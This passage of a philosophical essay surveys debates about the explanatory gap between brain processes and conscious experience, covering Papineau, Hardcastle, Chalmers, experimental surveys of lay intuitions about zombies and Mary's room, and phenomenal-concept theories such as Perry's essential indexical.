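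Papineau thinks that everyone, materialists included, is intuitively a dualist. Anyone who thinks of pain as something beyond the brain process will naturally wonder why the brain produces it, and why it produces that feeling and not another. On his view, people feel that something is missing because they have not really accepted that pain is a brain process.

One piece of evidence is the way scientists and philosophers talk. Many who call themselves materialists say the brain "generates" consciousness or "gives rise to" it. Fire gives rise to smoke, which is a different thing, but nobody says H2O gives rise to water. Papineau thinks these phrases make sense only for people who think of consciousness as an addition to the brain.

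This may well be true of some of them, but it does not explain the gap, because people can express their puzzlement in other words. Chalmers had already answered a similar complaint from Tom Clark about the phrase "arises from". He said we can instead ask why certain physical systems are conscious, which does not assume that consciousness is separate from them.

McLaughlin and Sobrado (2026), in *The Nature of Subjective Experience*, discuss the same phrase. The American philosopher Brian McLaughlin thinks experiences probably are brain states. He agrees with Papineau that nothing gives rise to itself, so if experiences are brain states, it is wrong-headed to ask why a brain state gives rise to a pain. But he thinks we can ask why people are in pain if and only if they are in that brain state, and that this question "cries out for an answer". He lists six possible answers, no two of which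 can both be true, including that the brain state causes the pain and that it is the pain. McLaughlin favours identity, and says it needs a justification but not an explanation. He grants that one kind of explanatory gap would remain, because no reasoning could lead from the concepts of neuroscience to the concept of pain.

Papineau's other piece of evidence is that zombies seem possible, even to materialists. A materialist who believes that pain is C-fibre firing should find it absurd that a zombie could have the firing without the pain. Similarly, people who know that Cicero was Tully find it incomprehensible that Cicero could have existed without Tully, since that would mean a man could exist without himself. Papineau infers that materialists who can make sense of zombies do not fully believe that pain is C-fibre firing.

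He considers the objection that names can also work as descriptions. If "Cicero" means "the greatest Roman orator" and "Tully" means "the greatest Roman statesman", then there could have been one without the other, since the best orator might have been a poor statesman. But this makes the contrast even more striking, because people still find the idea of Cicero without Tully absurd even though they have a way to make sense of it. They don't use such a description when they think of pain by how it feels, yet they easily imagine C-fibre firing without pain.

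This may not show disbelief. Early identity theorists had no doubt that heat is the motion of molecules, but they thought it might have been something else. If Kripke is right, they were wrong only about whether this identity was necessary. Materialists might make the same mistake about zombies while fully believing that pain is a brain process. Papineau could answer that the early theorists were thinking of heat under a description, such as "whatever causes this sensation", and that no such description is available for pain. So his evidence is stronger for pain than for heat, but it still depends on what people are doing when they imagine a zombie.

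Even if Papineau is right about what materialists believe, their disbelief may be a result of the gap rather than its cause. Suppose the police tell a woman that her frail, elderly neighbour is the burglar who has been climbing into third-floor flats. She may doubt this because she cannot see how he could do it. If they show her that his frailty is an act, she will no longer have that reason to doubt them. People may similarly doubt that pain is a brain process because they cannot see how it could be. Papineau's evidence fits this explanation as well as it fits his own.

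Papineau denies that the intuitive appeal of dualism is evidence for it. Most dualists today accept that physical events have only physical causes. If they are right, he argues, a separate conscious state could not make anyone say or believe anything, so people would find dualism just as convincing if it were false. This is a good argument against dualists who accept the premise. It does not help explain how pain could be a brain process, because Levine and others feel the explanatory gap without being dualists.

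Papineau expects people to keep feeling drawn to dualism even if everyone comes to accept materialism. He suggests several possible causes, mostly involving how people think about their own experiences, and leaves psychologists to choose between them. He compares this pull towards dualism to the feeling that the ground is still, which people have even though they know the earth moves. But physicists can explain why we don't feel the earth's motion, because the ground, the air and our bodies all move together, and almost steadily. Materialists who use the comparison would need to explain equally well how a brain process could hurt.

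### Hardcastle's sceptics

Hardcastle makes a blunter case against the demand in *The Why of Consciousness* (1996). She supposes that neuroscientists have found the brain activity that is consciousness, and calls it C. A sceptic accepts that C and consciousness always occur together but asks why C should be conscious. Hardcastle thinks the trouble lies with the sceptic's concepts. She has no explanation to offer, but she doesn't call it a brute fact that C is conscious either, because, like Levine, she thinks brute facts belong only to basic physics.

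To show this, Hardcastle imagines someone who accepts everything chemists say about H2O but complains that they have left out the wateriness of water, because water might have been made of XYZ. Another sceptic accepts what biologists say about living things but complains that they have left out the "aliveness of life", which might be a soul. Hardcastle thinks that no evidence could satisfy either of them, and that we should tell both to change their concepts and get on with the science. She would say the same to people who find consciousness mysterious.

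Chalmers replies that Hardcastle's sceptics ask their question the wrong way round. They ask whether water or life could have been made of something else. Even if life could have been, DNA would still explain life as we know it. People who feel the gap ask whether everything in the brain could have been the same without any experience. The matching question about water is whether all the H2O could have been there without any water. A sceptic who thought so would struggle to say what was missing, since a clear liquid would still fill the rivers and quench people's thirst. People who feel the gap can say that a zombie would be missing the way pain feels. They may be mistaken that this is something extra, but Hardcastle's comparisons do not show that they are.

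Hardcastle admits that the sceptics can also accuse her of having confused concepts, and she calls the result a stand-off. She explains it using the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that people give explanations to a particular audience, which has its own questions and its own idea of what would answer them. Neuroscientists explain a sea slug's withdrawal reflex by describing patterns of activity in its motor system, and other neuroscientists are satisfied. They will explain consciousness in the same way, by finding parallels between experiences and brain activity. Anyone who does not share their aims will not be satisfied, but Hardcastle thinks this is not the fault of the explanation.

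On van Fraassen's view, however, explanations answer an audience's questions, so a good answer to one question may not answer another. A fire officer who traces a house fire to faulty wiring has satisfied the insurers, but the owners may still want to know why the alarm didn't go off, and they aren't confused to ask. The view therefore allows neuroscientists to leave the sceptics' question alone, but gives them no reason to call it a mistake. Chalmers also objects to Hardcastle's description of materialism as a prior commitment. He says that people should accept materialism because it explains so much, and that its defenders therefore have to address what it seems unable to explain.

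Hardcastle weakens her comparison with water by conceding that there may not yet be a wider framework in which to place consciousness. Scepticism about water seems silly, she says, because we can place water within a large body of chemistry and physics, and to some extent we can do the same for life. Scientists know far less about the brain and the mind. If the framework is missing, she says, our intuitions are lagging behind, and we will have to wait before any account of consciousness can satisfy them.

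Hardcastle is not sure the concession is needed, because scientists already know of many parallels. Damage to different parts of the cortex takes away the ability to see shapes, colours or motion, and drugs can dull pain or cause hallucinations. But these are facts about which experiences go with which brain activity, and chemists knew similar facts about water long before they could explain why it is wet. The framework made water intelligible, and Hardcastle allows that it may be missing for consciousness. If it is, a person who asks for it is asking for something people already have for water.

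### An identity or a law?

Hardcastle denies that the link between C and consciousness is a brute fact, but Chalmers thinks her position makes it one. She infers the identity from correlations and uses it to explain them, but does not derive it from anything else. Chalmers objects, as he later did with Jackson, that such an identity is a basic law under another name. He accuses materialists of relying on an extra principle about the world while claiming to add nothing to it.

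In other cases, Chalmers says, scientists have to justify the identities they claim, as geneticists did by showing that DNA does what a gene does. He thinks that if materialists cannot do the same for experience, their theories will have the same structure as his own. Like him, they will study how experiences vary with brain processes and look for the simplest principles that connect the two, but they will call those principles identities rather than laws.

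Chalmers's own theory faces a version of this objection. In *Giving up on the hard problem of consciousness* (1996), Eugene Mills argues that Chalmers cannot explain why physical processes come with experience either, because he treats the relation between them as fundamental. Chalmers does not claim to explain his basic laws. He says we should expect a gap if the relation is a basic law, because explanations have to stop at basic laws. A dualist can therefore say why there is a gap, but cannot make the feeling of pain any more intelligible than a materialist can.

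Chalmers goes too far, though, when he says that the two theories would differ only in name. A law would link two separate things, so a dualist would have to say what the pain itself causes. If the brain process is enough to make someone pull away from a flame, the pain seems to play no part in causing the movement. If the pain is the brain process, it makes the person pull away, because the brain process does. McLaughlin thinks this is a great advantage of identity, and no law linking pain to the brain can offer it. It is a better reason to accept the identity than the correlations alone, which a law would also account for.

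So materialists may be justified in accepting that pain is a brain process even if it remains a brute identity. Papineau and Hardcastle also claim that it is a mistake to ask how the identity could be true, but they assume this without showing it. In 1752 people had good evidence that lightning is an electric discharge, and it was not a mistake to keep asking how a discharge could light up the sky.

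## What people outside philosophy find unexplained

Papineau's evidence that everyone is intuitively a dualist comes mostly from how philosophers and scientists talk. Psychologists and experimental philosophers, who use surveys to test philosophical claims, have asked other people similar questions. If only philosophers feel the explanatory gap, their training may produce it, but if most people feel it, an explanation of the gap also has to work for people without that training.

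People who say the mind is more than the brain can mean different things. Some believe in a soul that could outlive the body. Others doubt that science will ever explain the mind, or important parts of it such as love. Others sense that a brain state leaves a feeling unexplained, which is the explanatory gap. Someone can have one of these attitudes without the others. A churchgoer may believe in souls and still think nerves fully explain toothache. A novelist may doubt that science will explain love because no two couples are alike, without wondering how a brain could feel love. Levine, similarly, felt the explanatory gap but still favoured materialism.

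### Can science explain a headache?

In *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, the psychologists Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2018) report six studies of doubt about science. In the first, 317 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, rated 46 mental phenomena on a scale from 1 to 7. They said how strongly they agreed that science could one day fully explain each one, and whether that idea made them uncomfortable. Each person also rated the phenomena on one other quality, such as complexity.

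People had more doubts about phenomena that involve a subjective experience only the person having it can know (a correlation of −0.67, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). They also had more doubts about phenomena that are unique to humans or under conscious control. Complexity made almost no difference (−0.06).

This looks like the explanatory gap, but a second study with 218 people suggests otherwise. Gottlieb and Lombrozo asked separately whether only the person having an experience can know they are having it, and whether having it feels like something. Both ratings were associated with doubt that science could explain the experience, but once the researchers accounted for privacy and introspection, the feeling ratings did not help predict that doubt. This result is uncertain because the ratings were so closely related. Still, privacy is not what puzzles Levine, since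 a number someone is secretly thinking of is also private but need not feel like anything.

People were also not very doubtful overall. In a later study with 92 phenomena and another 317 people, the average rating was 4.76, above the neutral point of 4. The philosophers Fischer and Sytsma (2021) report in *Zombie Intuitions* that only 7 per cent of these people disagreed that science could one day fully explain having headaches, and only 8 per cent disagreed about feeling temperature by touch. Pain and warmth are the standard examples of the explanatory gap. The pattern of doubts was much the same among 299 Berkeley students, and doubt did not vary with how many psychology courses they had taken.

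These ratings cannot show that people feel no explanatory gap about headaches. They may have taken "fully explain" as a doctor would, to mean saying what caused the headache and what will stop it.

### Pain and water in the same survey

Díaz (2021), in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, asked members of the public about philosophers' comparison between pain and water. In the first of four online studies, 58 people read that every pain involves activity in the dorsal posterior insula, a part of the brain, and that the activity's exact location determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. They also read a similar story about water and H2O. They then rated, from 1 to 6, whether the brain activity fully explains the properties of pain and whether the feeling of pain is "just" that activity. They answered the same questions about water and H2O.

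About 80 per cent agreed with each statement about pain. The average for explanation was 4.38 for both pain and water. For identity it was 4.33 for pain and 4.59 for water, a difference too small to be significant in a group of this size. In a second study, 64 people read the full stories, shortened ones or none at all. The amount of information made no significant difference, and about 80 per cent again agreed about pain. But this time agreement was significantly higher for water than for pain, as Levine would expect.

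Díaz then tried to provoke the intuition. Another 60 people read that pain is subjective, that brain activity is objective, and that the relation between them has been controversial for centuries. Agreement fell to 47 per cent for explanation and 57 per cent for identity. The new story may have created a doubt, or it may have drawn attention to something that readers of the earlier one overlooked. Díaz sorted the reasons given by the 26 people who rejected the identity. Fifteen said something like "pain is more than just neural activity", and fifteen complained that the science was incomplete, with four people in both groups. These numbers are rough because the coders often disagreed about how to classify the reasons.

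In the last study, 119 people answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Díaz combined their answers into one score, on which 41 per cent leaned towards seeing an explanatory gap and 48 per cent leaned away from it. People who thought the science was good or complete leaned away from seeing a gap. Reflective people, and people who said they paid attention to their feelings, were no more likely than others to see one. Díaz concludes that people who report a problem are mostly reacting to unfinished science and not to anything about consciousness.

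In their separate answers, however, people leaned on average towards saying that pain is just the brain activity (4.66) and away from saying that it is a different thing (3.70). They also leaned very slightly towards saying that the activity cannot explain what it is like to feel pain (4.33). Someone who gave all three answers would hold roughly Levine's view. Averages do not show how many individuals gave this combination, and people also leaned slightly towards saying that the activity fully explains pain's properties (4.24). Even so, a single score does not distinguish accepting an identity from finding it intelligible.

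Most of Díaz's questions measure whether people accept the identity, and people who have just read that neuroscientists have studied pain for decades may take the scientists' word for it. The surveys are less informative about the explanatory gap than about Papineau's claim that everyone is intuitively a dualist. The high level of agreement is evidence against that claim, though Papineau could say that these people, like many materialists, accept the identity without fully believing it.

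Some researchers think most people lack the concept they would need to feel the explanatory gap. Díaz describes a 2010 study in which Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery asked philosophers and others about a robot. Most philosophers denied that the robot could see red or feel pain. Other people tended to deny that it felt pain but generally agreed that it saw red. Sytsma and Machery inferred that only philosophers group seeing red and feeling pain as states with a phenomenal character. In *No Problem* (2019), Sytsma and Ozdemir extend the study across cultures and argue that the philosophers' concept is not widespread.

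Critics reply that "seeing red" can mean just detecting red, as a camera might. A person also doesn't need a general concept of phenomenal character to be puzzled by one case. A child who has never heard the term can ask why a cut finger has to hurt. The philosopher Irvine thinks there is little evidence either way, and that we should take seriously the possibility that some people do not find consciousness puzzling.

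### Zombies and duplicates

In a survey of professional philosophers that Fischer and Sytsma cite, about 60 per cent said that zombies are conceivable and 16 per cent that they are not. Fischer and Sytsma suspected that the word "zombie" was partly responsible for this result. Film zombies have rotting bodies and no inner life. Philosophers explain that their zombies don't have rotting bodies, but readers may be unable to suppress the rest of the stereotype.

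To test this, they asked people to imagine that future scientists copy a person's body and brain molecule by molecule. The copy behaves just like the original, but "all is dark inside". Half the participants read about a "zombie" and half about a "duplicate", and all then rated whether the copy would have conscious experiences, feelings and so on. The participants were native English speakers from North America with little or no training in philosophy, who had visited the website for a free personality test. Only 247 of the 638 participants passed the checks on attention and understanding.

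The main comparison covers the 188 people who clearly agreed that the copy had the same brain and behaved in the same way. When the copy was described as a zombie, 39.8 per cent denied that it would have an inner mental life with feelings and emotions, compared with 20 per cent when it was described as a duplicate. For two other descriptions of consciousness, the figure fell from a little under a third with "zombie" to between 16 and 20 per cent with "duplicate".

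Frankish (2022), a philosopher who defends illusionism, agrees that this undercuts the evidence that zombies are conceivable. Chalmers (2022), in *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, doubts that the word "zombie" matters much, because philosophers made the same argument for years with phrases such as "absent qualia" and "imitation man", and it seemed no less effective. His impression is of how philosophers reacted, while the experiment tested people outside philosophy, so his impression and the experiment's result may both be right. The word also cannot explain why people find Levine's arguments about C-fibres and colours persuasive, since those arguments do not need it.

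The meaning of the 20 per cent figure is less clear. Fischer and Sytsma based the task on Chalmers's test of conceivability, in which people imagine a situation, suppose that it is actual and judge whether it fits the description. But the story described the duplicate as all dark inside, so participants who attributed feelings to it had either rejected part of the story or read it differently. In a preliminary study, some people took the phrase to mean that the creature was full of bad thoughts. Fischer and Sytsma reply that nothing in their story suggests this. They also cite a study by Anthony Peressini, who used literal wording with undergraduates and found that only 8 to 12 per cent thought such cases possible.

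A more serious difficulty is that many dualists would also expect a duplicate made in a laboratory to be conscious, because they believe in laws linking brains to experiences, and those laws would apply to the copy. The zombie argument requires only that nobody could rule out a priori a world without such laws. Fischer and Sytsma had a good reason not to ask about this directly, since in another preliminary study a quarter of participants called the scenario both conceivable and contradictory, or neither.

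The experiment comes close to testing for the explanatory gap, because someone who saw why a brain state has to hurt could not imagine that state without the pain. But participants' answers also reflect belief in souls. As Fischer and Sytsma had predicted, more religious participants were slightly less likely to say that the copy was conscious, since they may think that only God can supply a soul.

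### Does seeing red show up in the brain?

Iris Berent, a psychologist at Northeastern University, tested reactions to another imaginary case. Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room, and one day she sees a red rose. In *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology* (2023), Berent asked people how "transformative" this experience would be and whether it would show up in a scan of Mary's brain.

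In one experiment, 57 people read either about Mary or about Susan, a painter with a perfect feel for colour who takes a course in colour science. On average, readers rated Mary's experience, but not Susan's new knowledge, as transformative and likely to show up in the brain. The more transformative they thought Mary's experience was, the more they expected it to show up in her brain (a correlation of 0.48).

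Another experiment compared a rose that Mary consciously sees with one that flashes by too quickly for her to notice. The 29 participants thought the conscious experience was more transformative and more likely to show up in her brain. A repeat with 56 people had the same result. The 28 participants in a further experiment did not think a matching experience would transform an AI.

Berent argues that these answers are a problem for dualists. If people could tell that experience is not physical, she says, they should not expect it to show up in the brain, especially when it seems most significant. But a dualist who, like Chalmers, believes that laws link experience to the brain can expect it to show up there. Brain activity could indicate an experience without being that experience, just as a thermometer reading indicates a fever without being the fever. Berent acknowledges that her predictions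 add assumptions to what Chalmers wrote, and that those assumptions may be at fault.

Her scan question therefore measures whether people think an experience leaves a trace in the body. Their answers give some evidence about whether they see the mind as separate from the body, but little about whether they feel the explanatory gap. People who are sure that Mary's brain changes can still ask why that change comes with an experience of red.

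In *Consciousness isn’t “hard”* (2024), Berent contrasts Mary's story with the zombie story. The zombie story leads people to compare a mind with a body, which makes the mind seem immaterial. Mary's story leads them to compare seeing with knowing, which makes seeing seem bodily because people do it with their eyes. The experiments she describes there test only Mary's case. She concedes that her explanation of zombies is inconclusive, because people might find zombies conceivable either through a bias or because consciousness really is separate.

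### Are people born dualists?

Berent's explanation builds on a hypothesis from the psychologist Paul Bloom's book *Descartes' Baby* (2004). Bloom thinks that infants develop one way of thinking about physical objects and another about minds. They expect objects to be solid and to move when something pushes them, and they expect people to have goals and feelings. Because these ways of thinking develop separately, bodies and minds come to seem like separate things, so children would be dualists before anyone told them about souls.

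Some of the evidence comes from how long babies look at surprising events. In 2004, Valerie Kuhlmeier, Bloom and Karen Wynn reported that five-month-olds looked longer when a block seemed to move from one place to another without crossing the space between, but not when a person did. They suggested that infants do not see people as ordinary material objects. But two years later, Rebecca Saxe and colleagues found that infants of the same age do expect people to be solid.

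Other evidence comes from older children and adults. Berent asked the 56 people in the repeat of her rose experiment which mental traits would survive into an afterlife, if there were one, and which would appear in an exact replica of someone's body. They judged traits that involve knowledge or belief more likely to survive death than traits such as seeing, and less likely to appear in the replica. In Northeastern University's *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural* (2022), Berent says that young children and people in other cultures also have dualist beliefs. She attributes these beliefs to "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and feel from what they do. Northeastern University also reports that autistic people, who often find this harder, are less inclined to dualism.

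Adults' answers cannot show that dualism begins in infancy. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) instead traces people's intuitions about consciousness to lifelong learning about how experiences go with behaviour. People's dualism is also inconsistent. Berent notes that many people imagine the dead as needing food and drink. She explains this as a weak tendency towards dualism that other tendencies can override. That makes the hypothesis harder to test, because it then fits both people who treat the mind as bodily and people who do not.

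*Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness*, a 2025 survey, asked people the same questions about consciousness and digestion. They generally treated digestion as physical but were divided about consciousness. Those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul were more likely to treat consciousness as non-physical. If dualism is innate, many adults seem to have overcome it, at least in their survey answers.

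Papineau objects that Bloom's hypothesis explains too much. People have beliefs that they aren't thinking about and that don't feel like anything, such as the belief that Rome is in Italy. If people separate everything mental from everything physical, the idea that such a belief is a brain state should seem as strange to them as the idea that a pain is one. Papineau thinks it doesn't, and that people are inclined towards dualism about conscious feelings in particular.

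Berent's results suggest that he is partly wrong about this. Her participants did have dualist reactions to knowledge and belief, and these were stronger than their dualist reactions to seeing. But this makes it harder to explain the gap with Bloom's hypothesis. If the gap came from a general habit of separating minds from bodies, philosophers should use knowing a fact as their standard example of something no brain process could explain, but they nearly always choose pain or colour. Berent answers that new perceptions seem to change who a person is, and that people locate this inner self in the body. That may explain why Mary's first sight of red seems so important, but not why anyone finds it hard to see how the experience could be physical, since on Berent's account it seems more bodily than most mental states.

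### What intuitions can and cannot show

If hardly anyone outside philosophy felt the gap, that would not show that the gap was a mistake. Few people wonder why the sky is dark at night, but astronomers realised that the darkness needed explaining, because the sky would be bright if stars filled an endless and unchanging universe. It would not help dualists if everyone felt the gap either, since many people can share a mistake, such as expecting a heavy ball to fall much faster than a light one.

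Fischer and Sytsma argue that disagreement should still carry some weight. The minority who thought an unconscious duplicate conceivable were no better educated than the majority, so they see no reason to trust the minority more. But general education does not give people practice in judging what is conceivable, and their own preliminary study showed that most people do not use "conceivable" as philosophers do. Counting opinions also cannot settle what Chalmers and Jackson's perfect reasoner could derive.

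We can learn more from experiments that find out what causes a judgement. If someone finds zombies conceivable only because of horror films, their judgement does not support the zombie argument. It does not support materialism either, because a view can be true even if some of the evidence for it is bad. Berent likewise says that her results cannot settle what consciousness is, but she argues that if experience seems physical in one story and non-physical in another, people's intuitions cannot be tracking its nature. That shows at most that some of the intuitions are wrong. Others could still be right, just as a stick that looks bent in water correctly looks straight out of it.

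Díaz goes further and infers that there is probably no hard problem, because people who report one tend to think the science is poor or unfinished. But the cause could run the other way. Someone who already thinks brain activity cannot explain pain may judge the science incomplete for that reason. Díaz tested one version of this worry by checking whether people's attention to their own feelings accounted for the link, and found that it didn't. But the questions were about things like whether examining one's feelings helps with personal problems, and people can know very well what pain feels like without ever doing that.

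In a more direct study, researchers would ask people who accept both that water is H2O and that pain is a brain process whether they can see how each could be true. They could then teach the participants more chemistry and neuroscience and ask again. If both identities became easier to understand, that would suggest the gap comes partly from ignorance. If only the water identity did, Levine's contrast would no longer depend on philosophers' reactions.

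## Words like "I" and concepts of experience

Some materialists trace the explanatory gap to people's concepts rather than to the world. They need a clear case in which thoughts differ although nothing in the world corresponds to the difference, and the word "I" provides one.

### The trail of sugar

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. He circled a tall counter with his cart, and the trail grew thicker with each lap. When he realised that he himself was the shopper, he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart.

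Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but only later did he come to think "I am making a mess". He argues that no description of himself could replace the word "I" in that thought. The belief that John Perry was making a mess would explain why he checked his own cart only if he also believed "I am John Perry". Even if he thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, he would still have to think "I am that philosopher". He might also have forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket, in which case the description would be false of him but his thought "I am making a mess" would still be true.

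Philosophers call "I", "now" and "here" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, when and where. Perry gives similar examples for time and place. A professor knows that a meeting starts at noon, but he stays in his office until he realises that it starts now. A man who wrote a hiking guide to a wilderness knows every trail in it but is lost, because he can't tell which of three lakes he is standing beside. Two lost campers could accept everything in the guide and still disagree about where they are.

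None of these people discovers an additional fact about the shop, the meeting or the wilderness. A store detective who saw John Perry spilling sugar would know every fact about the spill, but would think "he is making a mess", because only Perry could truthfully think "I am making a mess". To explain this, Perry separates what a person believes from the state the person is in when believing it. He and the detective believe the same thing about the shopper, but only Perry is in the state that makes a person look in his own cart.

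Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever doubt that "I" is special, and in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) they called the whole topic an illusion. Ordinary names can have a similar effect, since a reporter desperate to interview Mark Twain may ignore Samuel Clemens at the next table. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry maintains that there are, in the sense he intended, and *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* describes his answer to Cappelen and Dever as "devastating". Materialists can use the example whoever is right, because names and indexicals both show that a new thought need not be about a new fact.

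Hikers can't learn where they are from a guidebook alone, because the same book serves people at every lake. Materialists who compare the concept of pain with the word "I" need an equally clear explanation of why people can't learn how pain feels from any account of the brain.

### Mary leaves her room

Mary, the character in Berent's experiments, comes from a story that Jackson published in the 1980s to argue that some facts are not physical. She learns all the physical facts from books in a black-and-white room. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that this was a fact of another kind, though he later changed his mind.

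Some materialists say that Mary learns no fact and only gains abilities, such as recognising red things by sight. Others accept that she comes to know something, but say that she knows it through a new concept of a state she had already read about. Shea explains in *Using Phenomenal Concepts to Explain Away The Intuition of Contingency* that people acquire this concept by having the experience, so Mary could not have acquired it in her room. Once outside, she can wonder for the first time whether this experience is the brain state in her textbooks, and may come to believe that it is. She then knows an old fact in a new way, like the shopper who realises that he is the one spilling sugar.

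This shows that Jackson's conclusion does not follow just from the claim that Mary learns something. It does not yet explain the gap, because people often acquire a second concept of something without being puzzled. A cook who learns that table salt is sodium chloride gains a new concept of salt, and a little chemistry is enough to explain why both concepts apply to the same substance. Materialists have to explain what about concepts of experience prevents a similar explanation.

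### Translating an experience

A simpler proposal is that an account of the brain offers the wrong kind of understanding. Harman's *More on explaining a gap* distinguishes objective from subjective understanding. To understand another creature's experience subjectively, you have to know what it is like to have it, which means knowing which of your own experiences would correspond to it. A purely objective account cannot always provide this. Harman sees no obvious conclusion to draw from this about what the world contains.

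Harman had earlier drawn a parallel with language. Suppose a linguist has a complete record of how Hungarians use the word "eső", including what the weather is like when they say it and what they do when they hear it. The linguist might be able to use the record to predict what Hungarians will say next, but does not understand the word without translating it into familiar terms and thinking "that means rain". Nobody concludes from this that the meaning of "eső" is something beyond what Hungarians say, do and think.

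Understanding in this sense is knowing what a term means, as opposed to knowing that an identity is true or seeing how it could be. Like the linguist's record, a description of the brain may leave nothing out and still not give a reader who has never been hurt the concept of pain that other people have. Bats find their way by listening for echoes, and people may never know what that is like, because they may have no experience of their own to translate it into.

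The parallel with translation is less helpful for people who already know what pain is like. A linguist with a good record of how Hungarians speak can work out that "eső" means "rain", and can see why the translation is right, because Hungarians say "eső" when it rains. A neuroscientist with toothache has both the objective account of pain and the experience itself. She can match the two as reliably as a translator matches words and still not see why this brain state goes with this feeling. So Harman's proposal explains why brain science can't teach anyone what pain is like, but not why people who already know remain puzzled.

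### Recognising, quoting and pointing

Theories of phenomenal concepts try to explain this remaining puzzlement. According to Chalmers, each claims that phenomenal concepts have some special feature, that people whose concepts have this feature will find an explanatory gap, and that a purely physical brain could have such concepts. If all three claims were true, scientists could explain why consciousness seems inexplicable, even if they couldn't explain consciousness directly.

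In 1990 the American philosopher Brian Loar proposed that phenomenal concepts are recognitional. Someone walking in the desert may notice an unfamiliar cactus and learn to spot others as "one of those", without knowing its name or any botany. A botanist may have a theoretical concept of the same species, but reasoning from the two concepts alone would not show that they apply to the same species. Loar thought that people recognise pains in a similar way. If so, the concept of pain contains no description of what pain does that facts about nerve cells could satisfy, which would explain why nobody can derive how pain feels from facts about the brain.

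The walker recognises the cactus by the experience it causes, which is distinct from the cactus, but Loar held that people recognise a pain by the pain itself, with no further property in between. He needed this claim to answer Black's objection that people must recognise their brain states by some second, non-physical property.

Papineau has compared phenomenal concepts to quotation. Just as a writer can mention the word "cat" by putting it between quotation marks, a person might think of an experience with a concept of the form "that state: ...", where the experience itself, or a faint copy of it in imagination, fills the blank. Balog defends a related view on which an experience is part of the concept of it. If so, a textbook could not supply the concept of pain, because a written description of pain does not include the experience. People who use the concept would also feel that they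 understood pain more fully than any description allows, because they would have a pain, or a faint copy of one, while thinking about it.

On a third view, the difference is in how people use the two kinds of concept. Christopher Hill developed this view from a suggestion of Nagel's, and he and McLaughlin have defended it together. People think about brains with one mental faculty and about feelings with another, and no reasoning leads from the first kind of thought to the second. We should therefore expect a gap even if both kinds of thought are about the same state.

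The remaining view, suggested by several philosophers including Perry in a 2001 book, is that phenomenal concepts are themselves indexical, like "I". On this view, when Mary sees red, she thinks "I am in this state now". She couldn't have learned that from her textbooks, just as the hiker couldn't learn from the guidebook where he was. The explanatory gap would then be as harmless as the gap between having a map and knowing where you are on it.

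Chalmers has two objections to the indexical view. First, only the lost hiker doesn't know where he is. Anyone who knew all the objective facts about the wilderness would know which lake he was standing beside. But a second scientist in a black-and-white room could know every physical fact about Mary and still not know what it is like for her to see a tomato. Second, Mary can learn something by looking at the tomato and thinking "this state is such-and-such", where "this state" means whatever state she is in and "such-and-such" expresses how it feels. If both expressions were indexical, she would be thinking only that this state is this state.

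These objections are convincing against the claim that phenomenal concepts are only indexicals. "I" refers to whoever is using it, and anyone can learn that simple rule. No similar rule would tell someone in a black-and-white room what red is like. The shopper example shows that a new thought need not involve a new fact, but it leaves open whether Mary's new thought does.

### The antipathetic fallacy

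The theories that appeal to recognition and quotation also suggest how people might mistake one thing for two. Papineau holds that the gap comes from an intuitive belief in dualism, and he has long suspected that this belief comes partly from a confusion he calls the antipathetic fallacy. Poets commit the pathetic fallacy when they attribute feelings to things that have none, as when they call the sea cruel. The antipathetic fallacy is the opposite, a refusal to accept that brain processes are feelings.

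A thought can be about an experience without including one, as when a dentist thinks about a patient's toothache without feeling any pain. People overlook this when they consider the claim that seeing red is activity in V4, a part of the brain that deals with colour. When they think of seeing red, they often see or imagine something red, but when they think of activity in V4, they don't. The phrase "activity in V4" therefore seems to leave out the experience, and they conclude that it must refer to something else.

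Sundström (2007), in *Is the Mystery an Illusion?*, objects that this mechanism would make people resist identities that do not trouble them. Papineau restates one of his examples as the claim that the experience of seeing red is John's most salient current experience. The first half may bring red to mind and the second half need not, but nobody feels that the two could not be the same. Sundström's own example compares the off-white he sees behind the text on his screen with whatever his brother is experiencing. He doubts that they are the same, since his brother may be asleep, but he does not feel that they couldn't be. He adds that people can think of pain while imagining it, or mention it in passing without any image, and readily accept that they are thinking of the same thing both times.

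Papineau answers that people may imagine red without noticing it when they think of John's experience, or may not imagine it when they think of seeing red. Either way, the two halves of the claim would match and no confusion would arise. The second suggestion cannot be right about the off-white, because Sundström is looking at it while he considers the question. The first is more plausible, but then we need to know why people imagine red when they think of "John's experience" but not when they think of "activity in V4". The natural answer is that they think an experience can be like this and brain activity can't, which is the dualist intuition the fallacy was supposed to explain.

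Shea doubts that thoughts about experience and thoughts about the brain differ in the way the explanation requires. Psychologists have found that ordinary concepts also call up sensory images. Prompting people to use a particular sense affects how quickly and accurately they confirm, for instance, that leaves rustle. Brain scans show activity in perceptual areas during tasks that seem to need only abstract thought. People can also use a phenomenal concept without having the experience, since someone can correctly think "I am not now seeing or imagining anything red".

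Papineau now accepts that people sometimes use a phenomenal concept without having or imagining an experience. He could still say that the confusion arises when they do have or imagine one, as philosophers usually do when considering this question. But Shea points out that most scientific identities also come with some difference in imagery. "Water" may bring a lake to mind and "H2O" a ball-and-stick model, yet nobody concludes that water and H2O are two substances.

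The philosopher François Kammerer argued in 2019 that the explanatory gap does not rest on a fallacy, though he did not think this refuted materialism. One reason to agree is that people can normally stop making a reasoning mistake once someone points it out, but people who understand the antipathetic fallacy still feel the gap. Papineau says that in his own case the intuition "continues to press, despite any amount of immersion in the arguments" (quoted in Robinson 2007, *Papineau's Conceptual Dualism and the Distinctness Intuition*).

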